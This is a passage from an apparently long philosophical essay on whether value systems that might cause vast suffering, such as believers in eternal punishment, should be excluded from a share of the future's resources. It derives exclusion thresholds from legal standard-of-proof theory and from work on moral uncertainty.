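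Counting only intentional deaths is a sensible way to find out who wants others to suffer, but it misses value systems that can cause vast suffering out of indifference. The essay considers factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, but the table leaves it out for what the essay describes as methodological and pragmatic reasons. A survey about hell would also miss a group that treats suffering digital minds as appliances.

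### Would cruel aims survive reflection?

If people had to reflect before using their shares, the survey might greatly overstate the danger. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* makes the optimistic case that a dictator's cruelty comes mostly from his job. A ruler who depends on a small circle of cronies must pay them off and crush his rivals, whatever he personally prefers. It also argues that he got to the top mainly by being competent, and that people exaggerate how evil the leaders of enemy countries are.

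Suppose the dictator still hates someone after reflection, whom the author calls Bob. The dictator could keep Bob in torment on Earth forever and leave the rest of the universe alone. To cause suffering on a cosmic scale, he would have to create trillions of new Bobs, which would be a strange thing to want. The author also doubts that indifference would lead to much suffering. The ideal cow for producing meat is a mass of growing muscle and fat with no mind, and the author expects something similar to hold for any purpose, because evolution made creatures suffer for reasons that an engineer would not share. In a reply to a critic, the author claims "90%+ confidence" about Putin in particular.

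A future under Putin might pass the author's test and still contain vast suffering. The post compares it with an empty universe or one controlled by an AI with inhuman values, and it accepts thousands of his enemies being in endless pain as long as the good elsewhere outweighs it. People dividing the future would face a different choice, because the resources they withheld from Putin would go to somebody else. The argument about the cow is also a guess about minds that nobody has built. If the cheapest mind for some task would suffer, avoiding that suffering depends on the owner caring enough to pay for another design. The author thinks a minuscule amount of concern would be enough.

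Commenters on the post mostly dispute the idea that cruelty is only a means to something else. They argue that some people enjoy terrorising others and wouldn't be satisfied by admiration. One commenter thinks a zealot may begin by wanting sinners in hell because God commands it, and end up feeling that a just world has sinners in hell. If he then learned that there was no God, he would still want them there. The author agrees that such people can exist but thinks they are rare, because true beliefs are useful and most minds would rather have them. The author also thinks the kind of fanaticism that could ruin the future is incompatible with holding power, since running a country requires a mind that works.

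Historical examples count against that last claim. As the fanaticism essay notes, Hitler set out his racial theory and his enthusiasm for violence in *Mein Kampf*, almost a decade before he came to power, and Lenin and Mao were probably also fanatics long before they ruled. All three were dogmatic about ideology but very shrewd about politics. The essay calls this compartmentalisation. A leader can reason well about armies and propaganda, where mistakes would lose him power, while treating his central doctrines as beyond question.

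The essay's main argument is that many fanatics reject the premise that knowing more should change what they believe. CEV asks what a person would want if he were more the person he wished he were, but a zealot may wish he were more devout and less prone to doubt. The essay's example is the leader of a theocracy who gets control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. An AI that cared about what he wanted might well conclude that he would rather be spared this and have the world made to match his scripture.

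Psychologists have some evidence that fanatics are unusually resistant to disagreement. *Discordant knowing* (Gollwitzer, Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues, 2022) studied people who feel certain of something while believing that most others think they are wrong. It found this pattern more often among fanatical opponents of vaccines and followers of a fanatical religious group than among other people. Resistance to evidence also extends well beyond fanatics. In a study cited in the fanaticism essay, about a fifth of participants leaned against the idea that people should change their beliefs to fit the evidence.

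All of this concerns people as they are now, with ordinary advisers and lifespans. The essay also cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which conversations with the AI model GPT-4 lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. The essay suggests that one could even persuade some fanatics to inquire honestly by telling them that, if they are right, more knowledge can only prove it. Real reflection might last for centuries, and nobody has evidence about reflection that long.

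In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they may lead to different values, and that nothing about the person need settle which is correct. A zealot might give up on hell after a century with historians of religion, but keep it after a century in a monastery. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why the common worry that an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a terrible future if it pursued them to the limit shouldn't also apply to small differences between people. If it does, a shared human nature doesn't guarantee that people will end up agreeing. But these doubts are about convergence, and people can end up with very different values without any of them wanting others to suffer.

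Reflection would probably remove much of the cruelty that rests on false beliefs about who did what or about what God wants. It would help least with people who want the suffering for its own sake or who refuse to reflect, and those are the people who make inclusion dangerous. Reflection also helps only if it happens before a group can use its share, because the group will use it for whatever it wants at the time.

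### Are we making grave moral mistakes now?

We can't use a survey to estimate how likely wrongful exclusion is, because surveys can't show which views are correct. The best-known argument that we should expect to be badly wrong comes from the philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. His inductive argument is that almost every society in history did things we now consider monstrous, such as keeping slaves, conquering its neighbours, or persecuting people for their religion, and most of the people involved saw nothing wrong. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first society to get everything important right, so we are probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it.

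Williams adds that a society can go wrong in many ways. It needs correct answers about which beings matter, what harms them, what it owes to foreigners and to people not yet born, and much else. Even if it is likely to answer each question correctly, it will probably get at least one wrong.

If we and the Romans disagree about slavery, at least one of us is wrong about something very important, so it doesn't help much to object that past societies look bad because we judge them by our own standards. A better objection is that modern societies have free debate and a habit of listening to people they used to ignore, so their chance of grave error may be lower than the historical average. But it would have to be far lower to defeat the argument, and people in earlier centuries also thought they had left barbarism behind.

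Suppose we are 90% sure that at least one moral view that almost everyone now rejects is correct. Any particular one of these views may still be very unlikely to be correct. If there are 100 of them, each equally likely to be right and independent of the rest, the probability *p* that a given view is right satisfies 1 − (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.9, so *p* is about 2.3%. With 1,000 views it is about 0.23%, and with only 20 it is about 11%. If the views contradict one another, so that at most one can be right, the 90% is divided among them, and each of the 100 gets 0.9%. Someone who defends the eternal punishment of heretics by saying that people once laughed at abolitionists has shown only that his view belongs to a very large group of rejected views, a few of which may be right.

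The views in the group also shouldn't all get the same credence. Most once-hated moral views that people now accept, such as religious tolerance and the abolition of slavery, extended protection to someone or let people live as they liked. It is hard to think of a view that people came to accept because it called for more torture. Present values influence which views are on this list, so it is not independent evidence, but it is a reason to give the defenders of digital minds much more credence than the believers in eternal punishment. Some milder form of the punishment view could still be correct. Most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, meaning that they think wrongdoers deserve to suffer to some degree, and a few serious philosophers agree.

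Williams's argument also bears on wrongful inclusion. When a society commits a catastrophe without knowing it, the people responsible are ordinary, respectable and in the majority. If factory farming is such a catastrophe, nearly everybody shares the harmful value system, and no committee would think of excluding it.

### What ranges does the evidence allow?

An estimate for an adult picked at random can start from the 7–25% of survey respondents who consistently favoured eternal punishment. If almost all of them meant it, and would still mean it after reflection, the credence that the person's values are harmful in this way could be as high as 25%. If one in ten would still mean it, the range falls to 0.7–2.5%. The one-in-ten figure is the optimistic estimate for Putin, applied here to everyone. The credence falls well below 1% if few of those who still meant it would spend much of their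 share on punishing people. These figures leave out threats and indifference, for which there is no comparable data.

A group that openly makes eternal punishment one of its final aims is easier to judge than a random adult, because its aims are known. The credence that it is harmful could be above 90% if it would receive its share before reflecting, or would refuse to reflect at all. The lowest defensible credence is perhaps 10%, but that figure comes from an estimate meant for a cynical politician, and even the optimists treat true believers as the exception. If a group hid such aims, the estimate for a random adult would apply to it.

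| Credence that... | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| a random adult's values are harmful through a wish to punish | well under 1% | 25% |
| a group that openly seeks eternal punishment is harmful | 10% | over 90% |
| a particular view that nearly everyone abhors would be vindicated | well under 1% | 10% |

The third row applies to one view at a time, but the chance of a wrongful exclusion grows with the number of views excluded. Suppose each excluded view has a 2% chance of being vindicated, independently of the others. A rule that excludes fifty views then has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of wrongfully excluding at least one.

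The number of people included also affects how likely wrongful inclusion is. If eight billion people each received a separate share to use as they pleased, and one in a million used it to build a hell, there would be 8,000 hells.

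## How sure should one be before excluding a value system?

Someone who knew exactly how likely each value system was to be harmful would still have to decide how much risk to accept. A value system gets no share if the credence that it is harmful is above the exclusion threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad wrongful exclusion is compared with wrongful inclusion, and a short calculation derives it from that comparison. Legal scholars have argued since the 1960s over almost the same calculation, which they use to work out how sure a jury should be before it convicts.

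### The threshold formula

Suppose a value system either is harmful or would be vindicated. Let *q* be the credence that it is harmful, so 1 − *q* is the credence that it would be vindicated. Let *E* be the loss from wrongful exclusion, meaning how much worse the future is if a vindicated system gets no share than if it gets one. Let *I* be the loss from wrongful inclusion, meaning how much worse the future is if a harmful system gets a share than if it gets none.

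Exclusion is a mistake only if the system would have been vindicated, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*)*E*. Inclusion is a mistake only if the system is harmful, so its expected cost is *qI*. Exclusion is the better choice when *qI* > (1 − *q*)*E*, which rearranges to:

*q* > *E* / (*E* + *I*)

Suppose that funding a vindicated system is worth +1, funding a harmful one is worth −3, and excluding either is worth 0. Then *E* is 1, *I* is 3, and the threshold is 25%. If *q* is the credence that the system is harmful, the expected value of giving it a share is (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−3) = 1 − 4*q*, which is also zero at 25%. The share is worth +0.2 when *q* is 20%, so the system should be funded, and −0.2 when *q* is 30%, so it should be excluded.

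The threshold depends only on *E*/*I*, the ratio of how bad wrongful exclusion is to how bad wrongful inclusion is. If wrongful exclusion is ten times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If wrongful inclusion is a hundred times as bad as wrongful exclusion, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

If dividing galaxies instead of villages makes wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion worse by the same factor, the threshold for exclusion therefore stays the same. Louis Kaplow (2012) makes this point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof*. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, so they don't by themselves justify a demanding standard of proof, though lawyers often cite them in its defense.

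The formula assumes that *E* and *I* can be placed on one scale, which conflicts with some moral theories. It also wrongly assumes that a value system must be either vindicated or harmful.

### Adding systems that are mistaken but harmless

Most value systems are probably neither vindicated nor harmful. Suppose funding a mistaken but harmless system is worth 0, the same as excluding it. If *h* is the credence that a system is harmful and *v* the credence that it would be vindicated, a share is now worth *v* − 3*h*. The system should get no share if *h* is more than a third of *v*, however likely it is to be harmless.

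This can lower the threshold a great deal. The 25% figure is correct only if every system that isn't harmful would be vindicated.

| Chance that the system would be vindicated, if it isn't harmful | Exclude when the credence in harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 0.7% |

The lowest defensible credence that the group openly seeking eternal punishment is harmful was about 10%, and the highest credence that any one widely abhorred view would be vindicated was also about 10%. A committee that applied the 25% threshold to this harm estimate would fund the group. But even with both figures as favourable to the group as possible, a share is worth 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. If the credence that the defenders of digital minds will be vindicated is 10% and the credence that they are harmful is 1%, their share is worth 0.10 − 0.03 = +0.07, so they should have it.

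Edward Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, proposes a similar change for civil trials. Lawyers usually describe the civil standard as a probability above 0.5. Cheng would instead compare the probabilities of the two sides' accounts, so neither has to reach a fixed number.

Setting the value of harmless systems at 0 assumes that nobody else would have done anything good with the resources. If other holders would have produced something worth 0.1, funding a system that is certainly harmless loses 0.1, and someone who considered only expected value would give it nothing. The people who collect galaxies or build shrines to themselves would then get nothing because they are wasteful, although nobody thinks they are dangerous. Anyone who wants them to have a share has to appeal to fairness or peace.

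### Ten guilty men

William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan showed how to turn a judgement of this kind into a standard of proof. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of lecture notes, gives his rule. A jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds

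1 / (1 + *Dg*/*Di*)

where *Dg* is how bad it is to acquit a guilty person and *Di* is how bad it is to convict an innocent one. If one puts *I* in place of *Dg* and *E* in place of *Di*, this becomes the exclusion threshold.

If Blackstone meant that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, juries should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 91%. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) derives the same threshold for murder by assuming that a wrongful conviction is worse the longer the undeserved sentence. In his illustration, a 30-year sentence makes it ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

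Other legal standards also imply how bad one error is relative to the other. The American civil standard, "more likely than not", makes sense if the two errors are equally bad. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence before they end a parent's rights or commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. Some lawyers loosely equate this with 75%, which would make a mistaken finding three times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the reverse of the ratio implied by the 25% threshold.

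Blackstone's sentence might also be about the number of errors of each kind, and people easily confuse the two readings. Allen and Laudan, as described in a Jotwell review, imagine 100 trials with 9 wrongful convictions and 90 wrongful acquittals. The ratio is exactly ten to one, but 99 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. A committee that made ten wrongful inclusions for every wrongful exclusion could likewise be wrong about almost every value system it judged.

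Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science and law, concludes in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) that a standard of proof should start from a comparison of two risks rather than from a ratio of errors. These are the risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime and the risk of becoming the victim of a falsely acquitted criminal. The second risk depends on how much harm each acquitted criminal goes on to do. This matters even more for value systems, since a single harmful system that controlled a galaxy could create more victims than there are people alive today. A fixed ratio of ten to one, or of one to three, is defensible only if somebody has estimated the number of those victims and included them in *I*.

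People also find it hard to say what costs they assign. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Laurence Tribe (1971) describes a way to find out by offering a juror gambles. The juror gives 1 to the best outcome, convicting a guilty person, and 0 to the worst, convicting an innocent one. If he thinks acquitting an innocent person is as good as a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst, that acquittal gets 2/3. Suppose acquitting a guilty person gets 1/2 by the same method. Then *E*, the cost of a wrongful conviction, is 2/3 − 0, and *I*, the cost of a wrongful acquittal, is 1 − 1/2. He should convict if the probability of guilt is above 4/7, or about 57%.

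*Decision Theory Reasonable Doubt and Utility Erroneous Acquittals* found that the certainty jurors say they require differs markedly from the certainty implied by the values they give the four outcomes. The study attributes this to confusion about which error is worse. A committee could check itself by making the same comparison. If a member accepts payoffs of +1 and −3 but wants 90% certainty before excluding anyone, at least one of those answers needs to change.

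### Is exclusion more like a conviction or a refused licence?

Tribe thought this approach unsuited to trials. He argued that the value of an outcome depends on the procedure that led to it, so convicting an innocent person whom the jury thought only 57% likely to be guilty is worse than convicting one against whom the evidence seemed overwhelming. The threshold is supposed to follow from how bad each error is, but if that depends on the probability of guilt, there may be no single threshold. The same problem arises for exclusion. If excluding a vindicated view on thin evidence is twice as bad as excluding it after a long and careful inquiry, *E* is 2 in cases near the line, and the threshold there rises from 25% to 40%.

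Tribe also thought there might be something immoral about condemning a man while acknowledging a one in twenty chance that he is innocent. Juries will always make some mistakes, but he saw a difference between making them despite one's best efforts and deciding in advance how many to accept. Günther is willing to use numbers, but his threshold for conviction can never fall below 50%, because a false conviction, unlike a false acquittal, punishes somebody who doesn't deserve it. By either standard, a 25% threshold looks outrageous, since it would condemn people who are probably innocent.

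Denying a value system a share, however, does not condemn anyone. Kaplow distinguishes punishing people for what they did from regulating what they will do, as when an agency licenses a driver, approves a drug or permits a merger. An examiner should be much surer that someone drives safely before letting him transport hazardous chemicals than before letting him drive a car. An agency may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if it helps those patients greatly and its side effects are mild. In such cases the right threshold of confidence can be very high or very low, depending on the harms and benefits. Günther's reason for a 50% floor also does not apply here. He deliberately leaves out the crimes that a wrongly acquitted person might go on to commit, but the main reason to exclude a harmful value system is to protect its future victims.

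A share is permission to use resources in the future, so refusing a licence is the better comparison. But refusing a licence rarely harms anyone as much as exclusion would harm the zealot who made his own values unchangeable. One can allow for this harm by counting every exclusion as a loss of, say, 0.2. Exclusion is then better only when 1 − 4*q* is below −0.2, and the threshold becomes 30%.

### Moving the threshold or improving the evidence

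A committee that wants fewer wrongful exclusions can raise its threshold for excluding a system, but it will then let in more systems that are harmful. It can also look for better evidence, which can reduce both errors. Kaplow says roughly that, in courts, accuracy determines how many mistakes there are and the threshold determines how they divide between the two kinds.

Suppose reviewers give a suspicion score to each of 200 value systems, of which 100 are harmful and 100 would be vindicated. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and harmful systems score two points higher on average. The reviewers convert each score into a credence that the system is harmful, and exclude systems whose credence is above the threshold. The last row shows a better review, in which the two averages are four points apart. The loss is the number of wrongful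 exclusions plus three times the number of wrongful inclusions, calculated before rounding.

| Review | Threshold | Vindicated systems excluded | Harmful systems included | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91% | 2 | 56 | 170 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 16 | 16 | 63 |
| Ordinary | 25% | 33 | 6 | 51 |
| Ordinary | 1% | 90 | 0 | 91 |
| Better | 25% | 4 | 1 | 8 |

With the ordinary review, the 25% threshold has the smallest loss, as the formula predicts, even though it excludes a third of the vindicated systems. It produces more mistakes in total than the 50% threshold, 39 against 32, but fewer of the more serious kind. The 91% threshold produces 58 mistakes. In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, Daniel Epps, a legal scholar and critic of the principle, describes it as accepting more errors overall in order to have fewer false convictions. The first row shows the same trade-off. The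 better review cuts the loss from 51 to 8, which no change of threshold could have done.

Better evidence takes time and money, and it helps only if the groups under review can't fake it. It also has to cover both wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion. Tribe warned that putting numbers on some of the relevant facts and leaving the rest vague may cause more mistakes than using no numbers, because people give the numbers too much weight. A committee dividing the future would face this temptation, since it would have survey figures on the harm a value system might do but none on whether it might turn out to be right. Its discussions would therefore tend to focus on the risk of wrongful inclusion.

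### When people respond to the threshold

So far the committee has sorted a fixed set of value systems, but people who know they face a test may change what they do. Epps argues in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) that the usual case for Blackstone's principle is incomplete because it weighs the harm of errors in individual cases and ignores the system as a whole. Tribe similarly objected that Kaplan's formula leaves out how many crimes people would commit under each standard and how many innocent people prosecutors would bring to trial.

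Kaplow builds his theory on these effects. A lower standard of proof deters harmful acts, because offenders expect to be caught and punished more often. It also discourages harmless acts that might look suspicious, an effect he calls chilling. For example, a surgeon who fears lawsuits may turn away risky patients. For Kaplow, the best standard for punishing past acts depends on how many acts of each kind a small change in the standard would prevent and how much those acts matter. The probability that a particular defendant is guilty matters only indirectly.

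In a division of the future, deterrence would mean that some groups gave up cruel aims to keep their shares. Deterrence might work on Alice, who had a reason to edit her own mind so that she sincerely wanted animals to suffer. If sincere cruelty meant losing her share, she would leave her mind alone. It would work much less well on a fanatic who would rather lose everything than renounce hell. Chilling would mean that people with strange but valuable moral ideas kept quiet or never developed them. The few hundred people who believe that digital minds can suffer might decide the subject was too dangerous to raise.

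A more lenient threshold can increase the number of wrongful exclusions because it reduces chilling, so more groups apply. Suppose that under a strict rule only 20 groups with unusual but correct views dare to apply for a share, and the committee excludes half of them, or 10. Under a more lenient rule, 100 such groups apply and the committee excludes a fifth, or 20. Wrongful exclusions have doubled, but 80 of these groups now have shares instead of 10. Kaplow shows that the same thing can happen in courts, so he thinks minimising the number of mistaken findings is a poor goal.

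How far this applies depends on when people learn about the threshold. If they learn about it only when the division begins, it can't have influenced their values, and the fixed calculation is right. If they know about it decades ahead, the committee has to weigh the two kinds of effects together, as Kaplow recommends for licences that require training or investment.

### Judging once, and with something to gain

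A legal standard of proof that does badly in one trial may do well over thousands, and a legislature that dislikes the results can change it, but a division of the future may happen only once. If a single committee judges many value systems at the same time, some of its mistakes might average out, but only if they have different causes. If all the reviewers share a blind spot, they will probably misjudge every system it affects, so a hundred judgements would provide little more safety than one.

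Courts also discover some of their mistakes, but Laudan points out in *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent* (2015) that almost nobody tries to measure false acquittals. The rule against trying a person twice for the same offence makes them permanent, and he has to estimate their frequency from indirect clues. *Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* objects that he hasn't shown that the standard of proof causes the error rates he complains of. If the frequency and cause of false acquittals are still unsettled after centuries of court records, a committee with no past cases should not expect to tune its threshold by experience. The mistakes it did notice would also be a biased sample, because wrongly including a harmful system leaves victims whom someone might find, while wrongly excluding a correct one leaves little trace.

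The most serious difference is that judges are supposed to have no stake in the verdict, while everyone who divides the future will have values of their own and may gain the resources they deny to others. Suppose a committee member would gain something he values at 0.6 from a rival's exclusion. He would prefer to exclude whenever 1 − 4*q* is below 0.6, which means whenever his credence *q* is above 10%.

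Tribe worried that even an honest juror who hopes the defendant is guilty will read the evidence in that light, and will also choose a lower standard of proof without noticing why. Partly for this reason, he wanted lawmakers to set the standard and juries to judge the facts. But he added that if wealth or status protects the constituents who matter most to lawmakers from false conviction, the rules may put everyone else at greater risk of it. People dividing the future could set the threshold for exclusion before anyone knew which value systems would fall near it. This would help prevent favouritism between obscure views, but large powers would already know who their rivals were and could still favour a threshold that excluded them.

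Kaplow thinks that the danger of governments prosecuting their political opponents may justify a very demanding standard of proof. The same argument supports a higher threshold for excluding value systems, but a higher threshold can also lead honest committees to admit systems they should exclude. Suppose a biased committee reports a 30% credence that a system is harmful, where an honest one would report 15%. Under a 25% threshold, the biased committee would exclude a system whose share is worth 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. Raising the threshold to 50% would prevent this mistake, but an honest committee would then admit a system that was 40% likely to be harmful, whose share is worth −0.6. Kaplow observes that governments prone to abuse often have real corruption to fight, and that honest and abusive prosecutions can look alike.

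### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two things. One is how strong the evidence must be, which the exclusion threshold settles. The other is who has to produce evidence and therefore loses if nobody does.

Presuming a value system innocent doesn't require starting with a tiny credence that it is harmful. Laudan (2013) argues the same about defendants in criminal law in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*. About 80% of the people who go to trial are convicted, and few of the convictions seem to be false, so most defendants are evidently guilty. Jurors needn't pretend otherwise, as long as they recognise that they haven't yet seen any proof. Tribe shows how badly the pretence could distort a verdict. Suppose some evidence is a thousand times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. A juror who started at 50% would end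 above 99.9%. One who pretended that the defendant was a random American, with a 1 in 200 million chance of guilt, would end at about 1 in 200,000 and acquit.

A committee should therefore start from its honest credence that the system is harmful and ask how far the evidence ought to move it. The standard measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2024) traces to work by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson in 1933. Here it is the probability of finding the evidence if the system is harmful, divided by the probability if the system would be vindicated. If those are the only two possibilities, the committee should exclude when this ratio exceeds *E*/*I* times the starting odds of vindication. With a starting credence in harm of 5%, the ratio must exceed 1/3 × 95/5, or about 6.3. With a starting credence of 50%, it need only exceed 1/3, so the committee should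 exclude unless the evidence is at least three times as likely if the system would be vindicated as if it is harmful.

A starting credence based on an accusation can lead someone to count the same evidence twice. Tribe noted that a juror does this by treating the indictment as a sign of guilt and then hearing the evidence that led to it. Someone judging a sect would make the same mistake by treating its bad reputation and the sermons that earned it as separate evidence.

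There are good reasons to make the challengers produce the evidence. They may gain from the exclusion, and a small group can hardly prove that nobody who inherits its share will ever misuse it. But a group knows its own aims better than outsiders do, and people who want to sell a new drug have to show that it is safe. Kaplow observes that the law's default varies. People may not drive until they qualify, but they may go about their lives unless someone makes the case for committing them to an institution. The default would hardly matter if the committee could weigh all the evidence for free, but it matters a great deal for a few hundred defenders of digital minds who can't afford lawyers.

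The burden of proof could also shift during the inquiry. Challengers would first have to show something specific about the group, such as a doctrine that demands eternal punishment, and the group would then have to explain why its share would be safe. Statistics about people in general shouldn't be enough to shift the burden. If a quarter of all adults might use a share to punish others, the same risk applies to whoever would receive the resources instead.

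If a group keeps its share because nobody proved it harmful, that doesn't show it is harmless. Similarly, Laudan (2010), in *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?*, argues that "not guilty" means only that guilt was not proven, and he questions whether courts should have only two verdicts. Courts have trouble with anything in between because they usually can't hold someone partly liable in proportion to the probability that he did it, but a group's share is easier to divide.

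Suppose a group receives a tenth of its full share. If the group would be vindicated, moral trade might make this small share worth half as much as the full one, or +0.5. If the group is harmful and the harm shrinks with the share, the payoff is −0.3. Leaving aside harmless systems, the best policy is a full share when the credence in harm is below about 16%, a small share between 16% and 62.5%, and nothing above that. But if a tenth of the resources could cause nearly as much suffering as the full share, the small share is worth −3 in the bad case, and giving the group nothing is better than giving it a small share when the credence in harm is above 0.5/3.5, or about 14%.

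## What if moral theories disagree about which error is worse?

The payoffs of +1 for funding a vindicated value system and −3 for funding a harmful one are moral judgements that people can reasonably reject. Someone with a suffering-focused theory, on which preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, might think a galaxy of torture is a hundred times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good. Someone else might think suffering and happiness matter equally. If both set *E*, the loss from wrongful exclusion, at 1, the first would set *I*, the loss from wrongful inclusion, at 100, and the second would set it at 1. The exclusion threshold, *E*/(*E* + *I*), is then about 1% for the first and 50% for the second. A committee that doesn't know which of them is right still has to choose a threshold.

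### Averaging the costs

The usual proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to that theory. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* defends this rule for theories whose stakes can be compared, partly because it treats moral uncertainty the way most people think one should treat uncertainty about facts.

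Suppose a committee has 90% credence in a theory on which *I* is 3, and 10% in a suffering-focused theory on which *I* is 100. *E* is 1 on both. The expected loss from wrongful inclusion is

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.7

and the threshold is 1/13.7, or about 7%, compared with 25% on the first theory alone. Take a value system that has a 10% chance of being harmful and would otherwise be vindicated. Its share is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 on the first theory and 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 on the second. The weighted total is 0.54 − 0.91 = −0.37, so the committee should exclude the system, even though it is 90% confident in a theory that favours funding it.

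The few hundred defenders of digital minds would also lose their share. Given a 10% credence that they would be vindicated and a 1% credence that they are harmful, the value of their share falls from +0.07 when *I* is 3 to about −0.03 (0.10 − 0.127) when *I* is 12.7.

But this calculation assumes that the good they might do is worth only 1 on both theories. If they are right about digital minds, they would prevent a great deal of suffering, which might be worth 100 on the suffering-focused theory. The expected value of *E* would then be 0.9 + 10 = 10.9, and their share would be worth 1.09 − 0.13 = +0.96. A suffering-focused theory therefore doesn't always favour exclusion, because it favours funding people who would relieve suffering. The committee has to estimate *E* and *I* separately for each value system.

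### Putting two theories on one scale

Gamblers can average their possible winnings because they measure them all in dollars. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that moral theories may have no such shared unit. Multiplying every payoff in a theory by the same positive number doesn't change which options the theory favours, so payoffs of +1 and −100 describe the same theory as payoffs of +0.03 and −3.

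If the committee uses the second pair, *I* is 3 on both theories, and the expected value of *E* is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.903. The threshold is then 0.903/3.903, or about 23%. Whether it should be 7% or 23% depends on what makes the suffering-focused theory unusual. Its supporters might care about suffering more than other people do, or they might care about it as much as everyone else but care much less about everything else.

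In an essay in *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this problem by comparing ordinary utilitarians, who count both happiness and suffering, with strict negative utilitarians, who count only suffering. The two groups plausibly agree about how bad a given amount of suffering is, since they would make the same choices whenever only suffering was at stake. That supports the 23% threshold. But someone who became suffering-focused after learning what torture feels like might say he had discovered that suffering is worse than other people think, which would support a 7% threshold.

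A committee could also set the scale by formula. The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested treating the gap between the best and worst options as the same size on every theory. Here that means dividing the first theory's payoffs by 4 and the second's by 101, which gives a threshold of 22.6%. Another philosopher, Andrew Sepielli, objected that one could just as well equalise the gap between the average and best options.

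MacAskill and Moorhouse also object to scales that depend on the best and worst possible futures. Since the 1920s, astronomers have learned that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a theory that puts no limit on value, this makes the best possible future vastly better. If the committee kept the gap between best and worst the same size, it would have to shrink every other difference in value on that theory. The theory would then have almost no influence on ordinary decisions, which would be absurd, because the size of the universe is no reason to disregard a moral theory.

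Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively recommend giving every theory's payoffs the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. They want each theory to have an "equal say", and they make that idea precise in two ways. Of the methods they consider, only this one follows from reasonable assumptions in both cases.

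To apply their method here, suppose payoffs of +1, 0 and −*I* are equally common. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 1.7 on the first theory and 47.4 on the second. If the committee divides each theory's payoffs by its standard deviation before averaging them, the threshold is about 23%. But the result depends on how common each payoff is. If only one case in 10,000 were harmful and the rest were split about evenly between +1 and 0, the threshold would be about 12%, because the harmful cases would add much less to the spread of the second theory's payoffs and the committee would shrink those payoffs less.

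| What the committee treats as equal on both theories | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The value of funding a vindicated system | 7% |
| The badness of funding a harmful system | 23% |
| The gap between the best and worst payoffs | 23% |
| The variance, if all three payoffs are equally common | 23% |
| The variance, if one case in 10,000 is harmful | 12% |

Judging how common the cases are from the decision at hand alone would mean setting a new scale for each decision. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues show that this can lead people to choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Their paper therefore recommends a single scale based on all the choices a person might face, weighted by how likely each choice was before the person knew anything about their situation. It is hard to say what those probabilities would be for a committee that divides the universe once.

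Giving every theory equal influence also has a drawback. Suppose one theory counts only humans, while another counts humans in the same way but also counts trillions of digital minds. More seems to be at stake if the second theory is correct. Equalising the variance rules this out, because it makes each human life count for less on the second theory than on the first.

The choice of scale can reverse large decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with two plans. The first has a 90% chance of producing a happy society confined to the solar system, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The second, bolder plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. They divide their credence equally among three utilitarian theories, which differ in whether they limit how good or how bad the future can be.

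If they treat the gap between extinction and the best future as equal on all three theories, the bold plan is far worse than certain extinction. If they equalise the variance, the cautious plan is slightly better. If they compare the theories in pairs, as they did with the two kinds of utilitarian, the bold plan is much better. They call such comparisons "very thorny" and avoid firm conclusions.

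In draft work, MacAskill estimates that moral uncertainty should lead us to give suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. If *I* were 4 to 10 times *E*, the threshold would be between 9% and 20%. This is only his estimate, but it suggests that neither 7% nor 23% is eccentric.

### Following the most likely theory

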